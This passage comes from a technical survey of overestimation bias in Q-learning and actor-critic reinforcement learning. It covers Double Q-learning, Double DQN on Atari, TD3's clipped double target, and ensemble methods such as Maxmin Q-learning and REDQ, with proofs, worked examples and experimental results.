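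(α/2) E[γ(Q_A(s′,b*) − Q_B(s′,a*)) − D(s,a)].

The reward cancels because it appears in the targets for both tables, so we only need to bound the difference in the inner bracket. If Q_A(s′,b*) is the larger of the two values, replacing b* with a* cannot decrease it, because a* has the highest value in Q_A. The difference is therefore at most the difference between the two tables' values for a*, which cannot exceed the largest difference between the tables. The same argument with the roles reversed covers the other case. Each update therefore moves D, on average, toward a value no larger than γ times its current maximum, so D shrinks to zero.

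Like the earlier theorem for Q-learning, this result doesn't show how fast the algorithm learns, so van Hasselt turned to experiments.

### Roulette and a small grid

In the first experiment, the agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets on a roulette wheel or walk away for $0. Almost every bet pays back $0.947 on average, a loss of about $0.053. After a bet, the agent returns to the same state and can bet again. The best policy is to walk away, and placing one bet first is worth about −$0.05. The discount factor was 0.95, and each trial updated all 171 actions.

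With a step size of 1/n, where n is the number of times an entry has been updated, ordinary Q-learning's estimates for the bets were between $22.63 and $22.67 after 100,000 trials. The larger step size 1/n^0.8 reduced them to between $9.58 and $9.64. An agent following either set of values would gamble forever. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster and did not underestimate them significantly.

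The narrow range of the estimates shows that the overestimate affects all the bets, not just a few lucky ones. Every bet leads back to the same state, so each target includes the highest of all 170 estimates, which spreads the error to every bet. Discounting removes this error very slowly. If all the estimates are too high by the same amount, a new target still contains 95% of that error, so with a step size of 1/n, trial n removes a fraction 0.05/n of it. Even without further noise, a little more than half of the error present after the first trial would remain after 100,000 trials.

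Roulette is unusually favorable to Double Q-learning. Nearly all the bets have the same value, so selecting the wrong one loses almost no value, and the double estimator should underestimate only slightly. Equal values also make the maximization bias in Q-learning as large as possible.

The second experiment had actions of unequal value. An agent starts in the lower left corner of a small grid and has to reach the upper right. Each move before the goal gives −12 or +10 with equal probability, an average of −1, and any action in the goal state gives 5 and ends the episode. The best policy takes five actions, so it earns (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2 per step. With γ = 0.95, its value at the start is

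5γ⁴ − (1 + γ + γ² + γ³) ≈ 0.36.

Van Hasselt ran both algorithms for 10,000 steps and averaged the results over 10,000 runs. Double Q-learning earned much more reward per step than Q-learning, but its estimate for the starting state was not much closer to 0.36, so the improvement came from ranking the actions better rather than from more accurate values. In preliminary runs with higher discount factors, Q-learning did even worse, consistent with the 1993 analysis, while Double Q-learning was almost unaffected.

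The comparison did not put Q-learning at a disadvantage. The agent explored less in states it had visited often, and mostly took the actions with the highest estimates. It therefore tried overrated actions more often than others and received rewards that could correct their estimates.

Van Hasselt also distinguished overestimation from deliberate optimism, an exploration method that gives high values to actions the agent has rarely tried. In roulette, the initial estimate of $0 was already optimistic, since every bet loses money on average. Q-learning raised the estimates far above $0 after many trials, when there was little left to explore.

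### An example with two states

A common textbook example shows how the bias can lead to a wrong decision. Every episode starts in state A, where the agent can move right or left. Moving right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Moving left also gives a reward of 0, but leads to state B, which has many actions, each of which ends the episode with a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and variance 1. The expected return from moving left is therefore −0.1, so moving right is always the better choice.

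All estimates start at 0, the step size is 0.1 and there is no discounting. Suppose the first action the agent tries in B happens to give a reward of 0.9. Its estimate rises to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is now the maximum in B. The next time the agent moves left from A, the target is 0.09, and the estimate for moving left becomes 0.009. Left is now the greedy action, because the estimate for moving right is 0.

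Positive rewards are common, since each draw from the distribution has a 46% chance of being above 0. A negative first reward does not lead the agent to avoid B, because the untried actions there still have estimates of 0, so the maximum cannot fall below 0.

With ε = 0.1, an agent that had learned the optimal policy would still move left 5% of the time, through random exploration. In simulations averaged over 10,000 runs, Q-learning strongly favored moving left at first. Even in the long run, it moved left about 5 percentage points more often than exploration alone would cause. The constant step size prevents the estimates from settling. An estimate that the agent keeps updating fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.23, more than twice the true difference in value between left and right.

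Double Q-learning showed almost no such preference. But all the actions in B have the same true value, so this example is also close to a best case for the double estimator.

### How long the bias lasts

Convergence proofs leave open how much experience is enough. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, derived a lower bound on the bias for a problem much like the two-state example. One move leads to a state with k actions, all of which have normally distributed rewards with the same mean and standard deviation σ. The estimates start at 0, and the step size for each entry is one divided by its number of updates. After Nk steps, the estimate for the first move is too high on average by at least

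γσ √(log k) / √(N π log 2).

The logarithms are natural, and the bound requires that exploration be spread sufficiently across the actions. The proof starts with a version of Q-learning that samples each of the k actions N times and only then updates the value of the first move. Each action's estimate is an average of N rewards, so its standard deviation is σ/√N, and a known inequality gives a lower bound for the highest of k such averages. Ordinary Q-learning updates the first move's value throughout, so that value also includes maxima from earlier, when the averages were noisier, and its bias is therefore at least as large.

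With ten actions, σ = 1 and γ close to 1, the bound is about 0.10 after 100 samples of each action. That equals the disadvantage of moving left in the two-state example, so even 1,000 samples in total may be too few to learn that moving left is a mistake. Because of the square root, halving the bound takes four times as much data. The bound applies only to this small problem, though it extends to function approximation if the additional errors are independent and normally distributed, which Döring and colleagues consider a rather special assumption.

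Döring and colleagues also describe a problem with a group of noisy actions on each side of the starting state. The actions on the left are worth more than 0 on average, and those on the right less than 0. If the right side has noisier rewards or more actions, Q-learning may overrate it and go right. A method that underestimates may undervalue the left side and also choose badly. Their method, ADDQ, therefore varies the correction from place to place. It estimates the spread of possible returns as well as their average, and relies more on Double Q-learning where the spread is relatively large.

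In 2026, Lee proved separate bounds for positive and negative errors in a Q-learning table, which apply to any finite problem of this kind. The maximum over the estimates is never lower than the estimate for a truly optimal action, so Lee can bound the negative errors by following one optimal policy. A positive error on any action can raise the maximum, so the bound for positive errors has to allow for every policy and may decay more slowly. With a constant step size, both bounds also include a noise term that never disappears.

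These upper bounds do not establish that Q-learning overestimates on average. The evidence for a difference in speed comes from Lee's examples. In ten runs of the two-state problem, all starting from the same table, the positive errors stayed large for longer than the negative ones.

Lee also constructed a case that can be solved exactly. A single state has two actions, both worth 0, and each leads back to that state. The discount factor is 0.9, and the program updates the first action 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Its estimate for the first action starts at −20, and its estimate for the second starts at +1.

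The second estimate is and remains the maximum. Its target is 0.9 times its current value, so each update removes only a tenth of the error it would remove if the target were correct. In the version without random sampling, with a step size of 0.05, the positive error takes about 1,400 steps to halve. The negative error halves in about 15 steps or fewer and eventually disappears.

The difference is large partly because the program in this example rarely updates the overrated action. If the first action were overrated and the second underrated, Lee's equations would give nearly equal rates of decay, with the positive error falling by 0.45% per step and the negative error by at least 0.5%.

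## 2015: overestimation in deep networks playing Atari

Most of the evidence for maximization bias had come from small problems such as roulette and grid worlds. In 2015, van Hasselt and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether overestimation also occurs in large problems, whether it makes the policy worse, and whether a change to the algorithm can prevent it. They studied DQN on Atari games, which seemed favorable for Q-learning because the games are deterministic and a deep network is flexible enough to approximate the action values closely.

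### A lower bound for any kind of error

The 1993 analysis assumed independent, uniformly distributed errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a lower bound that needs neither assumption. Suppose that all m actions in a state have the same true value V. The errors in their estimates add up to zero, so the estimates are correct on average across the actions, but the mean of the squared errors is C, which is above zero. Then

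maxₐ Q(s,a) ≥ V + √(C/(m−1)).

To see why, let M be the largest error and n the number of positive errors. The errors sum to zero without all being zero, so at least one is negative and n is at most m − 1. The positive errors add up to at most nM, and the negative errors must cancel them, so their sizes also add up to at most nM. The squares of the positive errors then sum to at most nM², and the squares of the negative ones to at most (nM)². All the squares together sum to mC, which gives

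mC ≤ nM² + n²M² = n(n+1)M² ≤ m(m−1)M².

Dividing by m(m−1) gives M² ≥ C/(m−1), which is the result.

With five actions and C = 1, the maximum is too high by at least 0.5, and by exactly 0.5 when four errors are +0.5 and the fifth is −2. The bound falls to 0.33 for ten actions, but only because it describes the arrangement of errors that produces the least overestimation. The average overestimation for ten independent normal errors was 1.54.

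The theorem applies to a single set of estimates, whatever the source of the errors, but it requires the errors to sum to zero across the actions in a state. If a network underestimates the value of every action in a state by a similar amount, the maximum can be too low.

In a second example, the bias arises from noiseless data. The state is a number between −6 and 6, and each state has ten actions with the same true value, which is sin(s) in one version and 2exp(−s²) in another. For each action, van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a polynomial to the exact values at eleven of the thirteen whole-number states. They left out a different pair of neighboring states for each action, so the ten polynomials differed. The highest of the ten was above the true value almost everywhere.

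Polynomials of degree 6 were not flexible enough to pass through all their samples. Polynomials of degree 9 fitted the samples better but had larger errors at the unsampled states. Thrun and Schwartz had blamed overestimation on inflexible approximators, but in this example extra flexibility increased it because the data were limited. When a second set of polynomials supplied the value of the selected action, the average error was much closer to zero.

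### The Double DQN target

DQN uses its target network, with the older parameters φ⁻, both to select the next action and to supply that action's value:

r + γ Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′,a′; φ⁻); φ⁻).

Double DQN selects the action with the main network instead:

r + γ Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′,a′; φ); φ⁻).

Suppose the main network gives two actions the values 1.0 and 1.2, while the target network gives them 1.3 and 0.9. DQN uses the target network's maximum, 1.3. Double DQN selects the second action, which has the higher value in the main network, and uses the target network's value for it, 0.9. For the same pair of networks, the Double DQN target can never be higher than the DQN target, because DQN always uses the target network's highest value.

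This change is smaller than adding a second table, as Double Q-learning does, because the program still trains only one network. It needs no additional parameters and leaves the rest of DQN unchanged, which makes the modified version easy to compare with the original.

### Predicted and actual returns

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained both methods for 200 million frames per game, which took about a week on one GPU. At regular intervals they paused training, let the agent play for 125,000 steps and averaged the highest estimated action value in each state it visited. After training, they ran the best policy and computed the discounted sum of rewards it collected from each state. Without bias, the estimates at the end of training should match these returns.

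DQN overestimated values in all 49 games, by widely varying amounts. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to its actual returns, which were often higher than DQN's.

The most extreme cases were Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where DQN's estimates rose so high that the published graphs use a logarithmic scale. Its scores in both games fell as the estimates rose. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that overestimation caused this instability. Combining off-policy data with function approximation can also make learning unstable, as in Baird's example, but Double DQN combines them too and was much more stable.

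### Scores on 49 games

To compare games with different scoring systems, researchers convert each score to a scale on which random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. In the standard test, the agent does nothing for up to 30 steps at the start of an episode, which lasts up to five minutes. A harder test allows 30 minutes and starts each episode from one of 100 positions taken from a human expert's games, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing one sequence of moves.

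| Test | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard starts, median | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| Standard starts, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | – |
| Human starts, median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Human starts, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The untuned version used settings chosen for DQN, which put it at a slight disadvantage. The tuned version updated its target network a third as often, explored less and used a single shared bias term in its last layer, so its additional gains do not all come from reducing overestimation.

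From standard starts, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18, and the two tied at zero in Montezuma's Revenge. With Double DQN, the score in Road Runner rose from 233% to 617%, while the scores in Centipede and Venture fell from 63% to 21% and from 32% to 8%. From human starts, Double DQN scored higher in 41 games and lower in 8. The Centipede score rose from 22% to 39% in this test, so its fall from standard starts is weak evidence that Double DQN is worse at that game. The DQN scores for the two tests also come from different publications.

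The results in Wizard of Wor complicate the argument from stability. From standard starts, Double DQN scored 111% and DQN 67%. From human starts, untuned Double DQN scored 155 points and DQN 246, both below random play's 804. Only the tuned version did well, with 6,201 points. In Asterix, however, untuned Double DQN scored 5,285 points from human starts, compared with 125 for DQN.

### Testing whether overestimation is the cause

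Overestimating every action's value by the same amount would not change the policy, and in Pong, DQN learned to play optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns. The falling scores in Asterix do not prove that overestimation causes poor play, since a failing network could produce both high estimates and poor play.

Estimated values can also grow when the target contains no maximum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) discusses an example in which two states have the estimated values w and 2w, where w is a shared parameter. All rewards are 0, so the correct value of w is 0. If the program updates only the first state, its target is γ × 2w. With γ = 0.9 and w = 1, the target is 1.8, so the update raises w, which raises the next target.

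To separate the possible causes in practice, they trained DQN variants on 57 games with 336 combinations of settings, repeating each run three times. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in size. They counted the runs in which an estimate passed that limit, for four different targets:

| Target | Network that selects the action | Network that supplies its value | Runs with impossible values |
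|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Main | Main | 61% |
| Inverse double | Target | Main | 33% |
| DQN | Target | Target | Below 33% |
| Double DQN | Main | Target | About 10% |

The first two targets both take the value from the main network and differ only in how they select the action, so the drop from 61% to 33% is good evidence that separating action selection from value estimation reduces inflated values. Taking the value from a target network also helped, and DQN already did this, so it was partly protected against overestimation.

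Runs with impossible values generally scored worse. Some Q-learning runs still played reasonably well with values around 1,000, apparently because the ranking of the actions stayed roughly correct. Many estimates climbed above a million and later returned to plausible levels, and none grew without limit.

The number of observed rewards in the target mattered at least as much as the choice of networks. With the plain Q-learning target, 94% of one-step runs produced impossible values, compared with 21% of ten-step runs. The best-scoring of the 336 combinations used ten-step targets and plain Q-learning, without a target network or a double target. These runs lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual length, so the results mainly apply to early learning.

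*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) also found little benefit from the double target once other improvements were in place. It combined Double DQN with five other extensions of DQN and then removed them one at a time. Double DQN by itself had a median score of 117% on 57 games, against 79% for DQN. Removing it from the full combination changed the median only slightly, raising the scores in some games and lowering them in others. Removing multi-step targets or prioritized replay, which favors transitions with large errors, caused a large drop.

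Hessel and colleagues suggested that the limited range of Rainbow's estimates may already have counteracted the overestimation that the double target is meant to reduce. Rainbow predicts a probability for each of 51 possible returns between −10 and +10, so its estimates cannot go above 10. The actual discounted returns were often higher than that, so the estimates were too low even without the double target. A wider range might make the double target useful again.

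*Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) describes a later agent that omits Double DQN. Its target averages over all the next actions, giving more weight to those with higher values, so there is no single selected action for a second network to evaluate. This averaging does not remove the bias by itself, because the target also includes a bonus for randomness that keeps the next state's value at least as high as the maximum. The agent still matched or beat human scores in 52 of 60 games. Its aggregate score was 7.4 times the human level, compared with 1.9 times for Rainbow, and a bigger image-processing network contributed most to this score.

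How a network generalizes may also inflate values. DQN has a separate output for each action, but all the outputs share the layers that process the image. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can inflate values after an action earns a positive reward. The update raises that action's value in the current state and also in the next state, because the two look almost the same. The maximum over actions in the next state is then more likely to select the same action, which raises the target for the current state again. In the simplest case, where this repeats for one transition with reward r, the estimate approaches r/(1 − γ).

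Double DQN offers little protection against this loop, since the target network generalizes in the same way. Evidence that the loop occurs is still limited. In the game Alien, which has 18 actions, Chen and colleagues counted how often the greedy action in the next state matched the action the agent had just taken, and found that such matches were consistently common. But an agent moving through a maze often has good reason to keep going in the same direction. The loop also cannot explain the most extreme values in the 2018 experiments, at least in this simple form, because with r = 1 and γ = 0.99 its limit is 100, the largest value possible in those games.

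### Why the target network is a poor second estimator

The double estimator requires two sets of estimates with independent errors, but in Double DQN the second set comes from an older copy of the first network. If the main network overestimates an action's value because of an error it has had for some time, the target network will usually overestimate it too. Immediately after each copy, the two networks are identical, so the Double DQN target is the same as the Q-learning target. The tuned version of Double DQN copied the network less often for this reason.

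Wang and Vinel (2020), in *Cross Learning in Deep Q-Networks*, argued that Double DQN often brings little improvement because its two networks are so similar. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, later compared Double DQN's predictions with the returns its agents collected and found that the predictions were still too high in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents earned no reward.

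### Training two value functions

Deep Double Q-learning, or DDQL, returns to the 2010 algorithm and trains two value functions, Q₁ and Q₂. Each has its own target copy, marked with a minus sign, and the target for Q₁ is

r + γ Q₂⁻(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q₁⁻(s′,a′)).

The target for Q₂ swaps the two roles. Both steps use target copies, so the targets stay fixed until the next refresh.

Nagarajan and colleagues made several other choices to keep training stable:

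- The two functions share every layer except the last, and their separate last layers start with identical parameters.
- Each function trains on its own random sample from a common replay buffer, so the two mostly learn from different transitions at any given moment.
- The program updates both functions together every eight steps, while Double DQN updates its one function every four. The total number of updates per function and step is therefore half as large.
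- The target copies change after every 7,500 updates. That is the interval of the tuned Double DQN, but it takes twice as many game steps because updates are less frequent.

They ran each method five times on 57 games. A quarter of the time, the simulator repeated the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one, so the games were not deterministic, unlike those in 2015. DDQL had a higher average score throughout training than Double DQN in 47 games. Its aggregate score was 31% higher, and it overestimated less in 42 games, although it did not eliminate overestimation. DDQL took only 11% longer to train.

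The less frequent updates alone do not explain the results. Double DQN did not improve when it also updated every eight steps. When DDQL updated every four steps, its scores fell, but it still overestimated less than Double DQN.

Two further versions separated the value functions more completely:

| Version | Parts that are separate | Aggregate score compared with Double DQN | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
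| DDQL | Last layer | 31% higher | Usually too high, but less so |
| DM-DDQL | Last two layers | 32% higher | Lower, often below zero |
| DN-DDQL | Entire networks | 23% higher | Lowest, often below zero |

More separation consistently reduced overestimation, as the theory of the double estimator predicts, but did not always improve play. In Centipede, the final score was about 4,940 for Double DQN and 4,990 for DDQL, then fell to 2,620 with two separate layers and 1,880 with separate networks. In Asterix, the final score rose with each increase in separation, from 13,400 to 27,600.

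In a test on 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each value function its own replay buffer, so that no transition trained both. This brought DDQL's average overestimation closer to zero but slightly lowered its scores. Combining separate buffers with entirely separate networks reduced the estimates further and made the scores much worse, possibly because each network had only half the data to learn from and no shared layers through which to benefit from the other half.

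## 2018 onward: taking the smaller of two value estimates

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) showed in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that maximization bias also occurs in DDPG and similar methods. This had not been obvious, because these methods train an actor network instead of computing a maximum over actions. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the smaller of their two estimates in the target.

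### Why an actor inherits the bias

Each training step shifts the actor's actions toward higher values according to the critic. Fujimoto and colleagues compared two small steps of equal size from the same policy. The first follows the critic's gradient and leads to a policy π_approx. The second, which is hypothetical, follows the gradient of the true values and leads to π_true. Write Q(π) for the critic's average estimate of a policy's actions and Q*(π) for their true average value. If the steps are small enough, each raises its own function at least as much as the other step does:

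Q(π_approx) ≥ Q(π_true) and Q*(π_true) ≥ Q*(π_approx).

Suppose also that the critic does not underestimate π_true on average. Then

Q(π_approx) ≥ Q(π_true) ≥ Q*(π_true) ≥ Q*(π_approx),

so the critic overestimates the policy that the actor really reaches. One step may add very little. But the inflated value enters the critic's next targets, and the actor then trains on the result.

The proof assumes that the critic does not already underestimate values, so it cannot establish whether overestimation occurs in practice. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG for a million steps on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were clearly too high on both robots.

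A further experiment on Hopper varied how quickly the target networks changed. With a fixed policy, the value estimates converged to similar values at every speed, though they fluctuated more without a target network. When the actor was also learning from the estimates, fast-changing targets made them diverge. Both cases used bootstrapping, so this is good evidence that training the actor to maximize the estimates contributed to the divergence.

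### The clipped target

Fujimoto and colleagues first tried the existing remedies. Their actor-critic version of Double DQN overestimated about as much as DDPG, because the actor changes slowly and the main and target networks stay nearly identical. A version of Double Q-learning with two actors and two critics reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it. Its critics learn from the same replay buffer and from each other's values, so their errors are not independent. In some states the second critic assigns a higher value to the first actor's action than the first critic does, and using that value in the target increases the overestimation.

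Clipped Double Q-learning prevents this by using whichever value is lower:

r + γ min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′)).

Here a′ is the actor's action in s′, and both values come from target copies of the critics. If Q₁ is 10 and Q₂ is 8, the target uses 8. If Q₂ is 12 instead, the target uses 10, whereas the double estimator would have used 12. Both critics learn from this target, and a single actor trains on Q₁.

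The minimum can easily be too low. Fujimoto and colleagues considered this much less harmful than overestimation, because the actor avoids underestimated actions and their values seldom enter later targets. Taking the minimum also lowers the estimate more where the critics are noisier, which steers the actor toward actions with more reliable values.

TD3 makes two other changes to DDPG. It updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, and it adds a little random noise to a′ so that a narrow peak in the critic's estimates has less influence on the target. To separate the effects, Fujimoto and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time. These are average returns at the end of ten runs of a million steps:

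| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the clipped target | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double Q-learning instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN instead | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without noise in the target | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
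| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with only the clipped target | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |

On the four-legged Ant, removing the clipped target from TD3 lowered the score by four fifths, and adding it alone to DDPG recovered most of TD3's advantage. But on HalfCheetah, adding only the clipped target lowered DDPG's score by almost 2,000 points. Removing it from TD3 raised the score by 260, which is too little to mean much, given that TD3's best scores on that task had a standard deviation of 859 between runs.

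### How far the minimum lowers an estimate

Suppose two critics estimate the value of the same action, with independent normal errors that average zero and have standard deviation σ. For any two numbers X and Y,

min(X,Y) = (X + Y)/2 − |X − Y|/2.

The first term equals the true value on average. The difference X − Y has standard deviation √2σ, so its absolute value averages √2σ × √(2/π) = 2σ/√π. The minimum is therefore too low by half of that on average, which is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ.

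Bootstrapping then compounds the error. If every target had this shift and nothing offset it, the estimates would settle γ × 0.56σ/(1 − γ) below the true values, or about 56σ for γ = 0.99. In TD3, the actor tends to select actions whose values are overestimated, which pushes the estimates upward.

Adding critics lowers the minimum further. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the lowest of ten estimates is 1.54σ too low on average, just as the highest is 1.54σ too high under the optimizer's curse. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) interprets the minimum as a lower confidence bound, meaning an average estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty.

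*Action Candidate Driven Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks* (2022) points out that a double estimator is usually already too low on average, and that clipping it by taking a minimum can only lower it further.

When the program does compute a maximum over actions, the two biases can cancel. Maxmin Q-learning, the method of Lan and colleagues, keeps k estimates of each action, takes the lowest for each, and then picks the action for which this lowest value is highest. With the assumptions of the 1993 analysis (n equally good actions and independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε), the expected bias in the target is

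γε(1 − 2t), where t = 1/(1 + 1/k) × 2/(2 + 1/k) × … × n/(n + 1/k).

With k = 1, t is 1/(n + 1) and the formula reduces to the 1993 result. Before discounting, and in units of ε, it gives:

| Estimates per action | 2 actions | 5 actions | 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.67 | +0.82 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| 3 | −0.29 | 0.00 | +0.19 |
| 4 | −0.42 | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −0.67 | −0.52 | −0.40 |

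Taking the minimum of three estimates almost exactly cancels the bias when there are five actions, and a minimum of four does so when there are ten. These figures assume that all actions have equal value. Where one action is clearly best, there is little upward bias to cancel, so the same minimum produces an underestimate. The right number of estimates therefore varies from state to state, but the algorithm uses the same number in every state.

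The table also holds ε fixed, but if the estimators share a fixed amount of data, each one becomes noisier as their number grows. Lan and colleagues calculate that the minimum of two such estimates has a variance one third higher than that of a single estimate based on all the data. The variance falls below that of the single estimate only with eight or more estimators.

### Averages, ensembles and truncated returns

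Averaging reduces the noise before the program takes the maximum. *Averaged-DQN* (Anschel, Baram and Shimkin, 2016) averages the values from the last K saved copies of the network. Under the analysis's assumption that the copies' errors are independent, this divides their standard deviation by √K and reduces the bias accordingly, but never to zero. In Asterix, where DQN's estimates grow uncontrollably, the average score rose from 196 to 8,365 with K = 15, close to the human score of 8,503. Consecutive copies of one network are unlikely to have independent errors, but in this game they evidently differed enough for averaging to help.

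Lan and colleagues compared averaging with Maxmin Q-learning on Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They added noise to the usual reward of −1 per step. With little noise, all the methods performed about equally well. When the noise had a standard deviation of 50, both Q-learning and the averaging method failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps, while Maxmin Q-learning was much more stable.

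In Maxmin Q-learning, the number of estimators controls both the bias and the noise. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) separated the two. Its method, REDQ, trains ten critics, but each target uses the minimum of a random pair. If all the critics' errors follow the same distribution, every pair has the same expected minimum, so the bias depends on how many critics are drawn, not how many are trained. The other critics still help because the actor trains on the average of all ten, which is less noisy.

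REDQ makes twenty critic updates for every step in the environment. This extracts more from each transition, but *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that it also increases overestimation. REDQ's ten critics also require a lot of computation. On Ant, REDQ reached a score of 5,000 after 153,000 steps. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method that combines the clipped target with a bonus for random behavior, needed 771,000. SAC performed poorly on Ant when it also made twenty updates per step.

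Chen and colleagues also measured how much the bias varied between states and actions. On the Ant task, averaging all ten critics gave a mean bias slightly closer to zero than REDQ's, but the bias varied more and the agent learned more slowly. An error that is the same for every action doesn't change their ranking, so how much the bias varies can matter more than its average. Taking the minimum over more than three critics made the value estimates so low that learning became unstable.

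In *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020) objected that taking the minimum gives only coarse control, because the number of critics must be a whole number, and that it ignores every estimate except the lowest. Each of their five critics predicts 25 values that describe the distribution of possible returns. Their method pools all 125 values, discards the highest few and averages the rest. Dropping two values per critic removes 8% of the total. On the Humanoid robot, the method's average score was 9,540, compared with 7,760 for SAC.

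The best number to drop was five per critic for Hopper, two for three other robots and none for HalfCheetah, where TD3's clipped target also brought no benefit. Kuznetsov and colleagues chose the number separately for each task, which gave their method an advantage. Even with nothing dropped, it beat SAC on HalfCheetah by 18,090 points to 12,410, so some of its gains must come from the larger networks, the predicted distributions or the averaging. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the method is sensitive to this setting, which a programmer would normally have to find by trial and error.

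### When overestimation helps

The argument that underestimates do little harm covers only the values that enter later targets, not exploration. An agent tries actions it overrates and collects rewards that correct the estimates, but it may never try an action it underrates. Kamil Ciosek and colleagues called this second problem pessimistic underexploration in 2019.

In *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Lai and colleagues illustrate the danger with a familiar action worth 1 and an untried one worth 2. The critic estimates their values at 1.01 and 2.1, and the method subtracts 0.01 and 0.5 for uncertainty. They conclude that the familiar action now looks better, but the adjusted values are 1.00 and 1.60, so the agent would still choose correctly. The order reverses only if the penalty on the untried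 action exceeds 1.1. A penalty can make the agent choose the worse action, but whether it does depends on the penalty's size relative to the difference in value.

Maximization bias is also a poor substitute for the deliberate optimism that van Hasselt contrasted it with. An optimistic method can use an upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus where the agent has little experience and reduces it as experience accumulates. Maximization bias instead grows with noise, so the agent may keep returning to states with random rewards even when it has little left to learn there. The bias helps exploration only when the noisy states also happen to be good.

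In Lan and colleagues' small environment, Q-learning was fastest when the eight noisy actions were worth more than the alternative of 0, and less biased methods were faster when the noisy actions were worth less. Each noisy reward was a fixed mean plus a random number between −1 and 1. The paper's text gives the means as +1 and −1, but a figure caption gives +0.1 and −0.1. The smaller values are more plausible because a mean of +1 would rule out negative rewards.

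With the positive mean, Maxmin Q-learning still made progress toward the best policy with two to eight estimators, but Double Q-learning settled on a worse one. With the negative mean, every method reached the best policy. Double Q-learning got there first, followed by Maxmin Q-learning with more estimators. These results are averages over 5,000 runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

Double Q-learning's failure is still somewhat surprising, because the eight actions are equally good and the double estimator should have no downward bias in that case. But the proof of this assumes that the estimates are correct on average. An agent that avoids actions after a few bad rewards leaves its estimates of those actions too low, which may be what happened here.

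If overestimation is useful mainly early in training, a program could allow it at first and remove it later. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* does this by changing the critic's loss function. The loss multiplies the squared error by τ when the target is above the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below. If the targets for an action are 0 and 1 equally often, the estimate settles at τ. During training, τ starts near 1, which approximates the maximum over the actor's possible actions, and falls steadily to 0.5, which gives the ordinary average for the current policy.

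In a small test with noisy values, the maximizing update learned quickly but settled on values that were too high, the averaging update was slower and less biased, and gradually changing τ was fast and nearly unbiased. On ten simulated movement tasks, gradually changing τ raised TD3's average score from 493 to 740 and SAC's from 658 to 746. It also worked better than keeping τ constant. However, a high τ also causes overestimation in random environments, because it gives more weight to high targets whether they result from a good action or from luck.

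### More actions and more agents

Having more actions increases the bias because the maximum covers more errors and each action gets a smaller share of the data. If an agent samples its actions evenly, going from 20 to 80 actions doubles the standard error of each average reward. The highest of the normal errors also rises from about 1.87 to 2.43 standard errors. Together, these effects multiply the bias by 2.6, even before bootstrapping.

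In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested Q-learning and Double Q-learning on a single state in which every reward had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. After 10,000 steps, Q-learning's highest estimate was too high and Double Q-learning's was too low, and both errors grew with the number of actions. Double Q-learning had shown no significant underestimation in van Hasselt's roulette experiment, which had 170 bets, but each trial of that experiment updated every bet. An agent that chooses its own actions can stop trying an action after a few low rewards, which leaves its estimate too low.

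Their remedy uses one table to list the K best actions and takes the highest value that the other table gives to any of them. With K = 1, this is Double Q-learning. When K equals the number of actions, the list includes every action, so the target uses the second table's ordinary maximum. Increasing K between these extremes gradually moves the bias from negative to positive. In Asterix, the method scored at least 53% more per episode than the competing methods, though a programmer still has to choose K.

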